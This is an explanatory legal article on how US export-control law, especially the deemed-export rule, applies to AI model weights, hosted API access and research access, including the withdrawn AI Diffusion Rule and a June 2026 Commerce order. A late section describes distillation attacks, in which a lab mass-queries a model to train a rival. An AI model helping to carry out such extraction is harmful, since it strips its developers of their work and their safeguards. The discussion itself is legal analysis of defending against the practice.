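# Deemed exports and AI models: how US export law applies to model weights, hosted access and research

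## How showing something to a foreigner becomes an export

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats the release as an export to that person's country. A company that would need a government licence to send the material to Beijing generally also needs one to show it to a Chinese citizen on a work visa in Boston. An engineer can make a deemed export by explaining a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting foreign colleague, and a company can make one by giving a foreign new hire access to a repository of controlled source code.

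The rule is older than today's AI models and fits them awkwardly. This began to matter in June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its Claude models. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines that directive.

How export law treats access to a model depends largely on what the person with access holds. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture, the design that fixes how those numbers combine, they make up a working copy that anyone with the files and enough computing power can run. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Under hosted inference, the weights stay on the provider's servers. The user sends a prompt, usually over an API (a channel through which one program calls another), and gets an answer. As the Harvard Law Review essay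 points out, that user never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

### The regulations and the statute behind them

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. Dual-use items have both civilian uses and military or similar ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

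That authority used to be less secure. Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), and a successor statute of 1979 expired for the last time in 2001. Presidents then kept the regulations in force for seventeen years by declaring a national emergency and invoking a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, until Congress passed ECRA, which has no expiry date.

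ECRA also put deemed exports into the statute. Its definition of "export", in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), covers both shipments out of the country and "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person inside it. The Harvard Law Review essay bases BIS's power over deemed exports on Congress's acquiescence, which understates the legal basis for that power, since Congress expressly included them in the definition. Anyone challenging a deemed-export order will therefore have trouble arguing that the agency invented the category, and will do better to dispute the meaning of "release" and "technology".

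### What the rules reach

An "item" is a commodity, software or technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an item is "subject to the EAR" if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is located. The rules also cover foreign-made items with enough controlled US content (generally more than 10 or 25 percent by value, depending on the destination) and certain foreign products of specified US technology or software. Exclusions include published information, the results of fundamental research, and items that another department alone controls.

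An item that is subject to the EAR is within the regulations' jurisdiction, but it does not necessarily need a licence. Even a pencil in an Ohio warehouse is subject to the EAR. Whether an item needs a licence depends mostly on the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive items into ten categories and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3E001, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology; a D would mean software. Each entry also gives the reasons for control, which determine the destinations that need a licence.

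Items that are subject to the EAR but not named on the list, such as the pencil, are labelled EAR99. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that exporters can generally send these items without a licence unless the destination is under embargo, the recipient is a restricted party or the end use is restricted.

### The text of the rule

The central provision of the regulations is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). Under paragraph (a)(2), a deemed export is a release or other transfer to a foreign person in the United States. The paragraph covers technology and source code "but not object code". Paragraph (b) treats the export as made to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency".

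The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* defines each of those terms. An individual is a foreign person if they are not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Technology is information necessary for activities such as developing, producing, using, repairing or refurbishing an item, and it can take any form, including a conversation. Source code is a program as people write it, which a programming system can turn into object code, the form a machine executes.

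The four words about object code do a lot. A company in Texas can give a foreign employee at the next desk a compiled program without making a deemed export, even if the program is on the control list. But if the company emails that program to the employee's old office in Shanghai, it has made an ordinary export under paragraph (a)(1), which covers sending any item out of the country in any manner. The carve-out works only inside the United States. (Encryption software has a separate definition of export, in section 734.17, and none of the examples here involve it.)

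The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) defines two kinds of release. One is a foreign person's inspection of an item, by eye or otherwise, that "reveals" technology or source code. The other is an oral or written exchange of technology or source code with a foreign person, in the United States or abroad. An inspection that reveals neither technology nor source code is not a release. A visitor who walks past a machine on a factory tour has in some sense inspected it, but has probably learned nothing about how to build one. BIS explained in 2016, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes, that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release.

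Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to cause a release of technology or software needs the same authorisation as for an export to the person who receives it. Handing over the password or key also requires authorisation if the giver knows that an unauthorised release will follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security does not count sending or storing unclassified technology or software as an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption that meets set standards and nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. Being able to access the encrypted file is not a release either.

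The present wording dates from June 2016, but the idea is older. The 2001 version of the regulations, reproduced for research universities in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), already counted a release to a foreign national in the United States as an export. Under the old text, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated a person's "home country" as the one that had most recently granted them citizenship or permanent residency. In the 2016 revision, BIS (2016) wrote that test into the regulation as part of a wider effort to bring its definitions closer to those of the arms rules.

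### Three people and one file

Suppose a California company owns source code for controlling a piece of chip-making equipment. The code's ECCN requires a licence for China and Iran but not for France or Canada, and no licence exception (a standing permission for exports that meet stated conditions) is available. An engineer opens the file and goes through it with three colleagues.

The first colleague is a Chinese citizen with a green card. The session is not an export and the company needs no licence, because a lawful permanent resident is not a foreign person, even if they are a Chinese citizen. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, this applies only once permanent residence has been granted. If the colleague's green-card application were still pending, they would be a foreign person, the session would be an export to China, and the company would need a licence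 before opening the file.

The second is a French citizen on a work visa. Showing them the code is a deemed export to France. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the code to France, and on these facts it would not. Many real listings are stricter and cover France. Under those, the company would have to find a licence exception or apply for a licence.

The third was born in Iran and is now a citizen of Canada. This too is a deemed export, and its destination is Canada, so again the company needs no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security has given nearly the same example, in which it would treat a Chinese citizen who became Canadian as Canadian. Keeping the Iranian passport would not change the answer, because the most recently obtained citizenship determines the destination. If a person's status is uncertain, however, the Bureau asks exporters to consult it,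 and it then weighs family, professional, financial and employment ties. Possible involvement with missile or nuclear programmes is one example it gives of what could make a status uncertain.

So the engineer has made two exports, and the company needed a licence for neither. If it had needed one for the Canadian colleague, birthplace would have been relevant again. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application should cover one person and give their place of birth, every other citizenship, education, jobs and military service. The agency's stated policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion to unauthorised uses or users and the applicant accepts the licence conditions. These normally include a yearly report on the person's immigration and job status.

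Employers usually have to consider deemed exports before a foreign worker's first day, because the petition for an H-1B visa, the main US visa for skilled workers, contains an export certification. The employer attests either that it needs no licence to release controlled technology to the worker or that it will get one before giving the worker access (Upadhyay 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*).

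A release can need a licence even when the control list does not require one. In one of its FAQs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers an Indian national who joins a US firm's training programme while on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the bureau's list of restricted parties. The technology needs no licence for India, but the firm must still apply for one because the visitor still works for the listed organisation, and a release to the visitor counts as a release to the employer. BIS can also write privately to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for stated transactions. Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter, and the June 2026 order took this form.

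### The same rule abroad

Controlled technology stays subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. Under section 734.14, releasing it abroad to a national of a third country is a deemed reexport to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a London laboratory lawfully receives controlled source code from California and shows it to a Chinese employee who has no permanent residency in Britain, the laboratory is presumed to have reexported the code to China. An Indian employee with British permanent residency counts as British, even on a trip to Germany.

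Without exceptions, this rule would require foreign companies to get US permission to staff their own projects. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.20 Activities that are not deemed reexports*, which codified guidance the bureau had posted in 2013, excludes several common situations. An organisation abroad that is itself authorised to hold the code can share it with a third-country national if it knows that the United States would have allowed the code to go to that person's country without a licence or under a licence exception. It can also share the code with a regular employee who is exclusively a national of countries on a list of close US partners, as long as the release takes place within those countries or the United States. Because of the word "exclusively", a second nationality counts here, although the main test ignores it. A Canadian who had kept Iranian citizenship would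 not qualify under this provision, though the more general one might still apply.

The conditions are stricter for regular employees of other nationalities. An employer can meet them, for example, by obtaining non-disclosure agreements, keeping records and screening staff for "substantive contacts" with arms-embargoed countries, such as regular travel there, a residence there or a salary from there.

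### How the arms rules differ

Weapons and military equipment come under a separate regime, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers. Items that ITAR exclusively controls are not subject to the EAR. ITAR's counterpart to "technology" is "technical data", broadly the information needed to design, make, operate or maintain a defence article. Both regimes count inspection and exchange as release. ITAR also counts the use of a password or key to let a foreign person "access, view, or possess" unencrypted technical data, according to the text reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.56 Release*. Under ITAR, then, enabling someone to possess the data in this way is itself a release. The EAR require authorisation for using a key when its use causes a release, which in the EAR means inspection or exchange.

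The regimes differ most in how they treat nationality. Under ITAR, a release counts as an export to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* instead lists country of birth plus all current citizenships. Both versions give the same result for an Iranian-born Canadian who once held Iranian citizenship. If the file in California had been technical data for a missile, the engineer would have exported it to Iran as well as to Canada.

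### The order of the questions

A lawyer assessing a possible deemed export first establishes what software or technology is involved, if any, and whether it is in the United States or of US origin. The lawyer then checks whether an exclusion, such as the one for published information, takes it outside the rules. If none applies, the next step is to determine whether anyone released it, either through an inspection that revealed technology or source code or through an exchange of either. If someone did, the lawyer identifies the recipient and the country that most recently granted that person citizenship or permanent residency. Finally, the lawyer determines whether the release requires a licence because of the control list, the recipient's identity, the end use or a letter from BIS.

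## Whether model weights are an item the rules can control

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. So whether a US laboratory needs a licence to give a foreign engineer its model's weights depends first on how the weights are classified. BIS has classified weights only once, as technology, in a January 2025 rule that it never enforced and formally withdrew in November 2026.

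### Technology, source code or object code

Model weights are numbers that a program combines with a user's input to compute an answer. People wrote that program's source code, and a company that shows its unpublished source code to a foreign colleague makes a deemed export. The weights themselves are harder to classify under the export rules.

Model weights do not fit the category of source code well, because nobody writes them by hand and no compiler turns them into object code. If a court classified them as source code anyway, the deemed-export rule would apply to them.

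Object code is a closer analogy. An automated process produces weights from things people wrote, much as a compiler produces object code, and anyone with the file can run the model without understanding how it works. But a computer cannot execute weights as instructions. It executes another program, which reads the weights as data.

If the analogy to object code holds, the deemed-export rule does not cover model weights, because it excludes object code. A laboratory in San Francisco could then copy its best model onto a Chinese citizen's work laptop without making an export, as long as the laptop stayed in the United States. BIS could not fix this by deleting "but not object code" from its regulation, because the deemed-export part of ECRA's definition of "export" has the same limit.

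Technology is the best fit of the three, mainly because its definition covers information in any form, and a file of numbers is information. But the information has to be necessary for doing something with an item, and it is not obvious what the item is. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says of the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models that Commerce did not identify any item for which the models were necessary.

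The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, offers a partial answer for weights. In its preamble, BIS described AI models as software programs and explained that a model without trained weights produces meaningless outputs. On this view, the program is the item, and the weights are the information necessary to use it. This reasoning is a little circular, because the weights are most of what makes the program worth having. A challenger could reply that the weights are part of the software, which would bring back the question of whether they are source code or object code.

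The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but this does not settle whether model weights are technology. Mayer Brown dates the word to at least 1996, well before today's AI models. The definition lists models as one of the forms technology can take, along with blueprints, diagrams and formulae. A scale model of a turbine blade, for example, would qualify if it conveyed how to make the blade. To count as technology, information in any of these forms must still be necessary for some item.

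If model weights are an item the rules can control, giving someone a copy is enough to make a deemed export. Section 734.13 covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology, so a transfer counts even though a person learns almost nothing by reading the numbers. Letting a visitor see a few of the weights on a screen is different, because so few numbers out of hundreds of billions reveal almost no technology.

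Weights might also be mere data, and so not a commodity, software or technology. In that case the EAR would not cover them, even if someone emailed them to Beijing. A court would probably resist that conclusion, but BIS has to rule it out before it can control weights on any basis.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule controlled

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips. It also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers have not published the weights.

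BIS listed model weights under ECCN 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. A technology entry ordinarily depends on other listed items. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing, producing or using listed computers and software. Entry 4E091 covered the weights themselves and did not name an item that they were necessary for.

The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A parameter is any value that a model learns in training, and an operation is a single mathematical step such as a multiplication. The Bureau of Industry and Security used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's capability, and acknowledged that better measures might be developed. It chose 10²⁶ because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling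 the smaller models would have achieved little.

Exporting weights above the threshold required a licence for every destination. BIS reasoned that anyone who obtained a copy could duplicate it and send it anywhere instantly, and could more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into hosted versions. It would therefore presume denial for any recipient based outside the United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan.

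One exception to the licence requirement let a company based in a listed place, or with its ultimate parent there, receive weights almost anywhere, as long as it stored them in a facility that met set security standards. The exception did not extend to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. A US company could have kept its own weights in a secure data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not have used the exception to obtain the same weights, even for an office in Germany.

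The entry exempted open-weight models by excluding "published" parameters, in line with the general rule that published material lies outside the EAR. BIS also gave policy reasons for the exemption. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of open weights, including safety research by small independent groups, outweighed the risks "for now".

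Note 2 to the entry also excluded closed models that were no better than open ones. BIS did not control a closed model if its training took fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would require to match the most advanced open-weight model. An adversary has little reason to steal a closed model when a stronger one is free to download. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or the Note 2 number, whichever was higher, and it would have risen as open models improved. BIS specified that better training algorithms should not lower the Note 2 number.

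### How to count the operations

The count included the first, general phase of training and everything after it, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data. In BIS's example, a simple network with *N* parameters takes about 2*N* operations to process one piece of training data and another 4*N* to work out how to adjust the parameters, so training on *D* pieces of data takes about 6*ND* operations. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every piece of data, would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens, the fragments of text on which language models train.

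BIS added a rule for machine-generated data because developers could otherwise have stayed below the threshold by training a small model on a large model's output. The rule applied when more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train that model too. If a company used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model entirely on unpublished output from a model with unpublished weights, and that other model had taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the new model's count would be at least 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

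### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies take an open-weight model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS did not want to control all of these models, so it exempted those whose additional training stayed within a limit. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher.

Law firms' summaries of the rule differ on what the 25 percent is a share of. Going by the text, it is a share of the Note 2 number, the operations needed to match the most advanced open-weight model, and not of the operations used to train the open model the company started from. The two numbers are the same only when the company started from the most advanced open-weight model and that model's developers trained it as efficiently as published methods allow.

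Suppose the best open model available was trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and matching it would take the same amount. A quarter of that is 2 × 10²⁵, which is less than the fixed figure of 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the fixed figure is the limit on additional training. If the best open model took 2 × 10²⁶ instead, the limit would be a quarter of that, or 5 × 10²⁵. The limit is a quarter of the Note 2 number whenever that number is above 10²⁶.

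The table applies the test to six closed models derived from open ones. The total number of operations matters as well as the number added, because the entry did not cover models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total.

| Operations in the open model | Operations to match the best open model (Note 2) | Limit on additional training | Additional training | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
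| 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | Not controlled: total below 10²⁶ |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled: within the limit |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Not controlled: within the limit |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |
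| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |

In the last row, the company started from an open model that had taken a lot of computation to train, but a rival had released a better model that took less. Matching the rival's model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the limit is a quarter of that, or 3 × 10²⁵. If the 25 percent were a share of the computation used to train the starting model, the limit would be 5 × 10²⁵ and the derived model would be exempt.

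In the second row, the additional 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations would exceed the limit if the fixed figure were 2 × 10²⁵, as BIS stated in the preamble. But the control list entry, which is the operative text, sets the figure at 2.5 × 10²⁵.

### Weights trained abroad, and foreign staff

BIS also used a foreign direct product rule to extend the controls to weights that foreign companies trained outside the United States. This type of rule brings foreign-made goods under the EAR because US technology or equipment was used to make them. BIS treated a data centre as a factory and its chips and servers as the factory's major components. If the chips and servers were subject to the EAR and fell under any of several listed ECCNs for advanced chips and computers, any weights above the threshold produced with them were also subject to the EAR.

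A laboratory in Paris with French staff, money and code would have come under the rule if it trained a model on such chips. It would then have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, even after fine-tuning or compressing the model on other hardware.

The licence requirement for foreign staff was much looser. It did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of companies that were based in one of the 19 listed places or had an ultimate parent there. The term comes from section 734.20 of the EAR, where it covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contract workers. In the preamble, BIS described the exemption more broadly, as applying to "persons employed by" these companies, but the operative text would not have covered a summer intern or a visiting academic.

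This exemption depended on the employer, not the employee's nationality. A Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a San Francisco laboratory could have worked with the weights without a licence, although BIS would have reviewed an application to send them to a company in China under a presumption of denial. However, the exemption lifted only the worldwide requirement, which BIS had imposed for regional stability. BIS also controlled the entry on anti-terrorism grounds for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an Iranian citizen in the same job might still have needed a licence.

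The exemption is also the best evidence of how BIS classified weights under the deemed-export rule. The rule doesn't cover object code, so BIS would have had no deemed exports to exempt if it had considered weights object code. Agencies sometimes write exemptions out of caution, but this one is consistent with the letter E in the entry's number, which denotes technology.

### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it. The Trump administration took office between those dates. In May 2025, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS issued the rule in January 2025, which some commentary mistakenly gives as the date of the rescission.

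For the next eighteen months, the Commerce Control List still included a worldwide licence requirement for model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had publicly declined to enforce. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about the remote use of advanced chips, took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and confirmed that the earlier rule "has never been enforced".

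Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed. The foreign direct product rule for model weights applied only to weights specified in 4E091, so without that entry the rule covers nothing. BIS kept some of the chip provisions, including the worldwide reach of a separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### What can still reach weights

No entry on the control list now names model weights. If they are an item at all, they are EAR99 by default, and a company can share them with most foreign colleagues without a licence.

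An older entry, ECCN 4E001, might still cover some specialised models. It controls technology for developing "intrusion software", broadly software that defeats a computer's defences, with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. Someone could argue that this technology includes the weights of a model trained only to write such software. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model. Mayer Brown contrasts "necessary" in the statute's definition of technology with "required" in the EAR. The EAR's general definition also uses "necessary", but "required" appears in its rules for individual entries, where it covers only the part of a technology that is peculiarly responsible for an item's controlled features. Few of a general-purpose model's weights would meet that test.

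BIS can also act without a list entry, through the controls on end uses and end users in Part 744 of the EAR. These apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 items. Under section 744.22(b), BIS can inform a company that it needs a licence for specific transactions if it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. This is quick because BIS does not have to write a new regulation. The power concerns particular users in particular countries, but Commerce based a worldwide requirement on it in the June 2026 order. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for doing so.

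The other authority Commerce cited in that order is 50 U.S.C. § 4817, a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. This section is the more natural basis for a broad control on frontier weights because it does not require Commerce to point to a military-intelligence user. However, Commerce must show that the weights are an emerging or foundational technology, and a company that regards its weights as software could contest that.

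Neither route avoids the problem of classification. Part 744 can require a licence for an item that is not on the control list, but a company that gives weights to a foreign employee in California makes a deemed export only if the weights are technology or source code. If they are object code, the company has not exported anything, so a licence requirement for exports does not apply.

BIS could instead put weights back on the list. It issued the AI Diffusion Rule without prior notice or public comment, relying on an exemption in ECRA, and made the rule effective two days before publication. The November 2026 rescission does not prevent BIS from doing the same again with a different threshold.

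If BIS wanted to control model weights before it had written a permanent entry, it could use the 0Y521 series, a temporary category on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests this for AI models once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it. A published entry would show every developer what is controlled, which a private letter to one company does not. The Y stands for the product group letter, so BIS would have to choose between 0D521, for software, and 0E521, for technology. If it chose software, it would still have to show that weights are source code before the deemed-export rule applied to them.

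## Whether using a hosted model is an export

Most foreigners who use a US company's model use it through hosted inference and never hold a copy. Under current rules, this is very probably not an export of the model, even if model weights count as technology. The weights stay on the server, and since 2009 BIS has told cloud companies that letting customers use a computer or program is different from sending it to them.

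### One prompt, there and back

Suppose someone in Berlin asks a US company's model for help with a spreadsheet, and the model runs in a data centre in Virginia. The user's computer sends the server the question and an API key, which identifies the account. This step cannot be an export because it brings data into the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its 2016 definitions rule that the EAR do not regulate imports.

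The server splits the question into tokens and runs them through the model, which computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The server picks one of the more likely tokens and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Every run uses the weights, but they stay in the data centre. The server then sends the answer to Berlin as text.

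Only the model's answer leaves the country, so the company has not sent the model itself to Berlin. If the answer contains controlled information, the company may have exported that information, just as it might have if an employee had written the answer.

Now suppose the user is an Indian citizen on a work visa in Chicago. The same data stays within the United States, so the rule on sending items abroad does not apply. The exchange could count as an export only if the company released or otherwise transferred technology or source code to the user, which would make it a deemed export. The user has seen only some advice about a spreadsheet, and no part of the model itself.

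To treat both exchanges as exports, Commerce would have to argue that the model in some sense left the country in the first and that the user in some sense saw inside it in the second. Its June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models relied on both ideas. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the order covered "sending or taking" the model abroad and "release of the model" to a foreign national.

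Where the server is can matter more than where the user is. If a US company runs its model on a server in Frankfurt, it exports the weights to Germany when it copies them there, before anyone sends a prompt. Exporting weights to most destinations requires no licence today, because weights are classified as EAR99 by default.

### What BIS told the cloud companies

BIS has issued three advisory opinions on cloud computing. The first (BIS 2009) concluded that renting out computing capacity over the internet is not subject to the EAR, because the provider is not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. But the EAR do apply to any software or manuals the provider sends customers for using the service, unless they are publicly available.

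The company that requested the opinion also wanted to know who exports the results when a customer abroad downloads them. Under the EAR, an exporter has to be in the United States, and this customer is not. The provider is, but the customer gets the main benefit of the download. BIS concluded that the provider is not the exporter, unless it acts as the customer's agent, and that the customer cannot be one either. (In CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, researchers at a Georgetown University centre describe the customer as the exporter, which is not quite what BIS wrote.)

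This opinion fits a company that rents out chips better than one that answers prompts. The customers it considered ran applications that the provider could not see, whereas an AI company supplies the model, receives the prompts and generates the answers itself. BIS warned that any difference from the facts it considered might change the obligations.

The second opinion, from January 2011, concerned the provider's own staff. A cloud company's network administrators, some of whom are foreign nationals, can sometimes see what customers store there. BIS reasoned that the provider is not an exporter and so does not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors or screens a customer's controlled technology. In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Clif Burns objected that the word "deemed" is there because a company can be a deemed exporter without being an exporter,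 just by giving foreign nationals access to controlled technology. Burns has a point, and an AI company should not rely on this opinion for its own weights. BIS was considering customers' technology, but a laboratory that gives a foreign engineer access to its model's weights is sharing its own.

Hosted inference most resembles the service considered in the third opinion, BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). Customers used the software entirely on a provider's server without downloading it, an arrangement now called software as a service. BIS concluded that "there is no export of software" in this case. The foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, as happens when someone prompts a hosted model.

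The company had asked about encryption software that required a licence for export to some foreign governments. BIS saw no basis for requiring a licence if those governments used the software on a server in the United States. It reached the same conclusion for a server abroad, as long as the provider had lawfully exported the software to the server's location. So even if BIS put a model on the control list as software, a foreign customer's use of the hosted version would not be an export of the model.

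But BIS added that "there may be export of technology" in this setting, and did not explain when. It probably meant that the processed data can contain technology, as when a design program returns a drawing of a controlled part. The remark could still help Commerce, because BIS classified model weights as technology in its January 2025 rule, and under that classification its conclusion about software does not cover them. Commerce would then have to show how the technology reached the user.

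Advisory opinions are a fairly weak source of law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that these three depend on their facts, focus on providers and were never a comprehensive set of rules. The firm also credits the 2014 opinion with allowing software as a service to grow quickly, because companies did not have to treat every customer interaction as a potential export. A reversal would therefore unsettle many software services besides AI.

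Some services need a licence even though they involve no export. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a US person must get a licence before providing a service that they know will directly assist certain missile programmes, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS confirmed in 2009 that this applies to cloud providers, and that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the service will give such assistance. The rule would apply to an AI company that knew a customer was using its model to develop a nerve agent. CSET saw controls on US persons as the only part of the EAR that could restrict cloud services for users in China, and suggested that BIS could arguably expand them. But it doubted that this would work well, because providers did not have to find out where their customers were, and foreign providers could take Americans off their China sales teams.

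Economic sanctions, which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers, are separate from export controls and can cover services themselves. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a user in Iran. The US cloud provider might not be exporting software to that user in BIS's view, but it would be exporting a service in violation of the sanctions.

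### Why potential access is not release

The 2016 definitions rule carries more weight than the advisory opinions because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed it publicly, responded to comments and put the result into the regulations. Under section 734.15, an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code. BIS explained in the rule's preamble that "theoretical or potential access" does not meet this test because "such access, by definition, does not reveal technology or software".

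Three commenters asked BIS to make the regulation more explicit, for example by requiring that an inspection "actually" reveal technology. BIS declined because it thought the intent was already clear. The phrase about potential access therefore appears only in the preamble. Someone challenging a deemed-export order would have to rely on the word "reveals" in the regulation and cite the preamble as evidence of what it means.

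At about the same time, the State Department dropped its policy that theoretical access to technical data counted as an export under the arms rules, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions*. So the US government had already given up the broader test that Commerce would now need.

BIS told two commenters who asked about services that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from the controls on US persons and a ban on servicing items involved in a violation. The reply is consistent with the cloud opinions, but it covers services in general.

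An ordinary API key for a hosted model differs from the "access information" covered by the EAR's rules on passwords. Access information, such as the password to an encrypted folder of blueprints, lets someone read encrypted technology or software in unencrypted form. An ordinary API key lets a foreign customer send prompts to the model but not read its weights.

### The argument from distillation

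Commerce's best argument that access is release is based on distillation, in which a laboratory sends a model a huge number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The laboratory never receives the original model's weights, but its own model can acquire some of the same abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will argue this risk makes access equivalent to release. Anthropic's own complaints would help the government, since the company has often said that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by systematically querying them.

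In October 2026, members of Congress from both parties also proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor complained that such attacks reward stealing over innovation.

The argument has some force, because controlling the weights achieves less than it seems to if a company cannot email them to a laboratory in Beijing but can sell it enough answers to train a rival model. Commerce could also find some support in the text of the rule. Inspection does not have to be visual, and BIS gave hearing and touch as other examples in 2016, so a million carefully chosen prompts could perhaps count as an inspection of the model.

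However, this argument would treat the million prompts together as the release, and a single prompt reveals almost nothing. The argument might support an order to stop one laboratory's extraction campaign, but it would not support cutting off an accountant in Lyon who is not distilling anything and at most could.

The Harvard Law Review essay's main reply is a comparison with object code (compiled programs). The deemed-export rule does not treat sharing object code as a release, even though people can reverse engineer it to reconstruct the source code. The essay argues that giving someone access to a model should likewise not count as a release just because they could use that access to distill it.

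Commerce could answer that BIS's regulation excludes object code by name but not hosted models, and that the exclusion does not cover sending object code abroad. Neither answer helps Commerce much. A foreign employee who receives a compiled program has all of it and can reverse-engineer it, whereas the user of a hosted model receives only its output. The point about sending object code abroad is also weak because the user in Berlin has not received any.

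A laboratory that secretly distils a model would be the one causing any release, by the reasoning the Bureau of Industry and Security applied to hackers in 2016. The Bureau concluded that a hacker who breaks into a database of controlled technology causes the release, and that the database's owner is not responsible unless the owner conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. The model's provider would be in a worse position if it had identified the distillation campaign and kept selling to the account.

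In January 2025, BIS addressed the concern about training on another model's output by counting the computation used to produce that output towards the threshold for controlling the new model's weights. It did not treat the queries as exports, so the approach did not restrict ordinary users.

### How much access amounts to a release

Besides text answers, companies offer deeper kinds of access to hosted models, especially to researchers, and some of these reveal much more about the weights. The legal answers below assume that weights count as technology under US export law.

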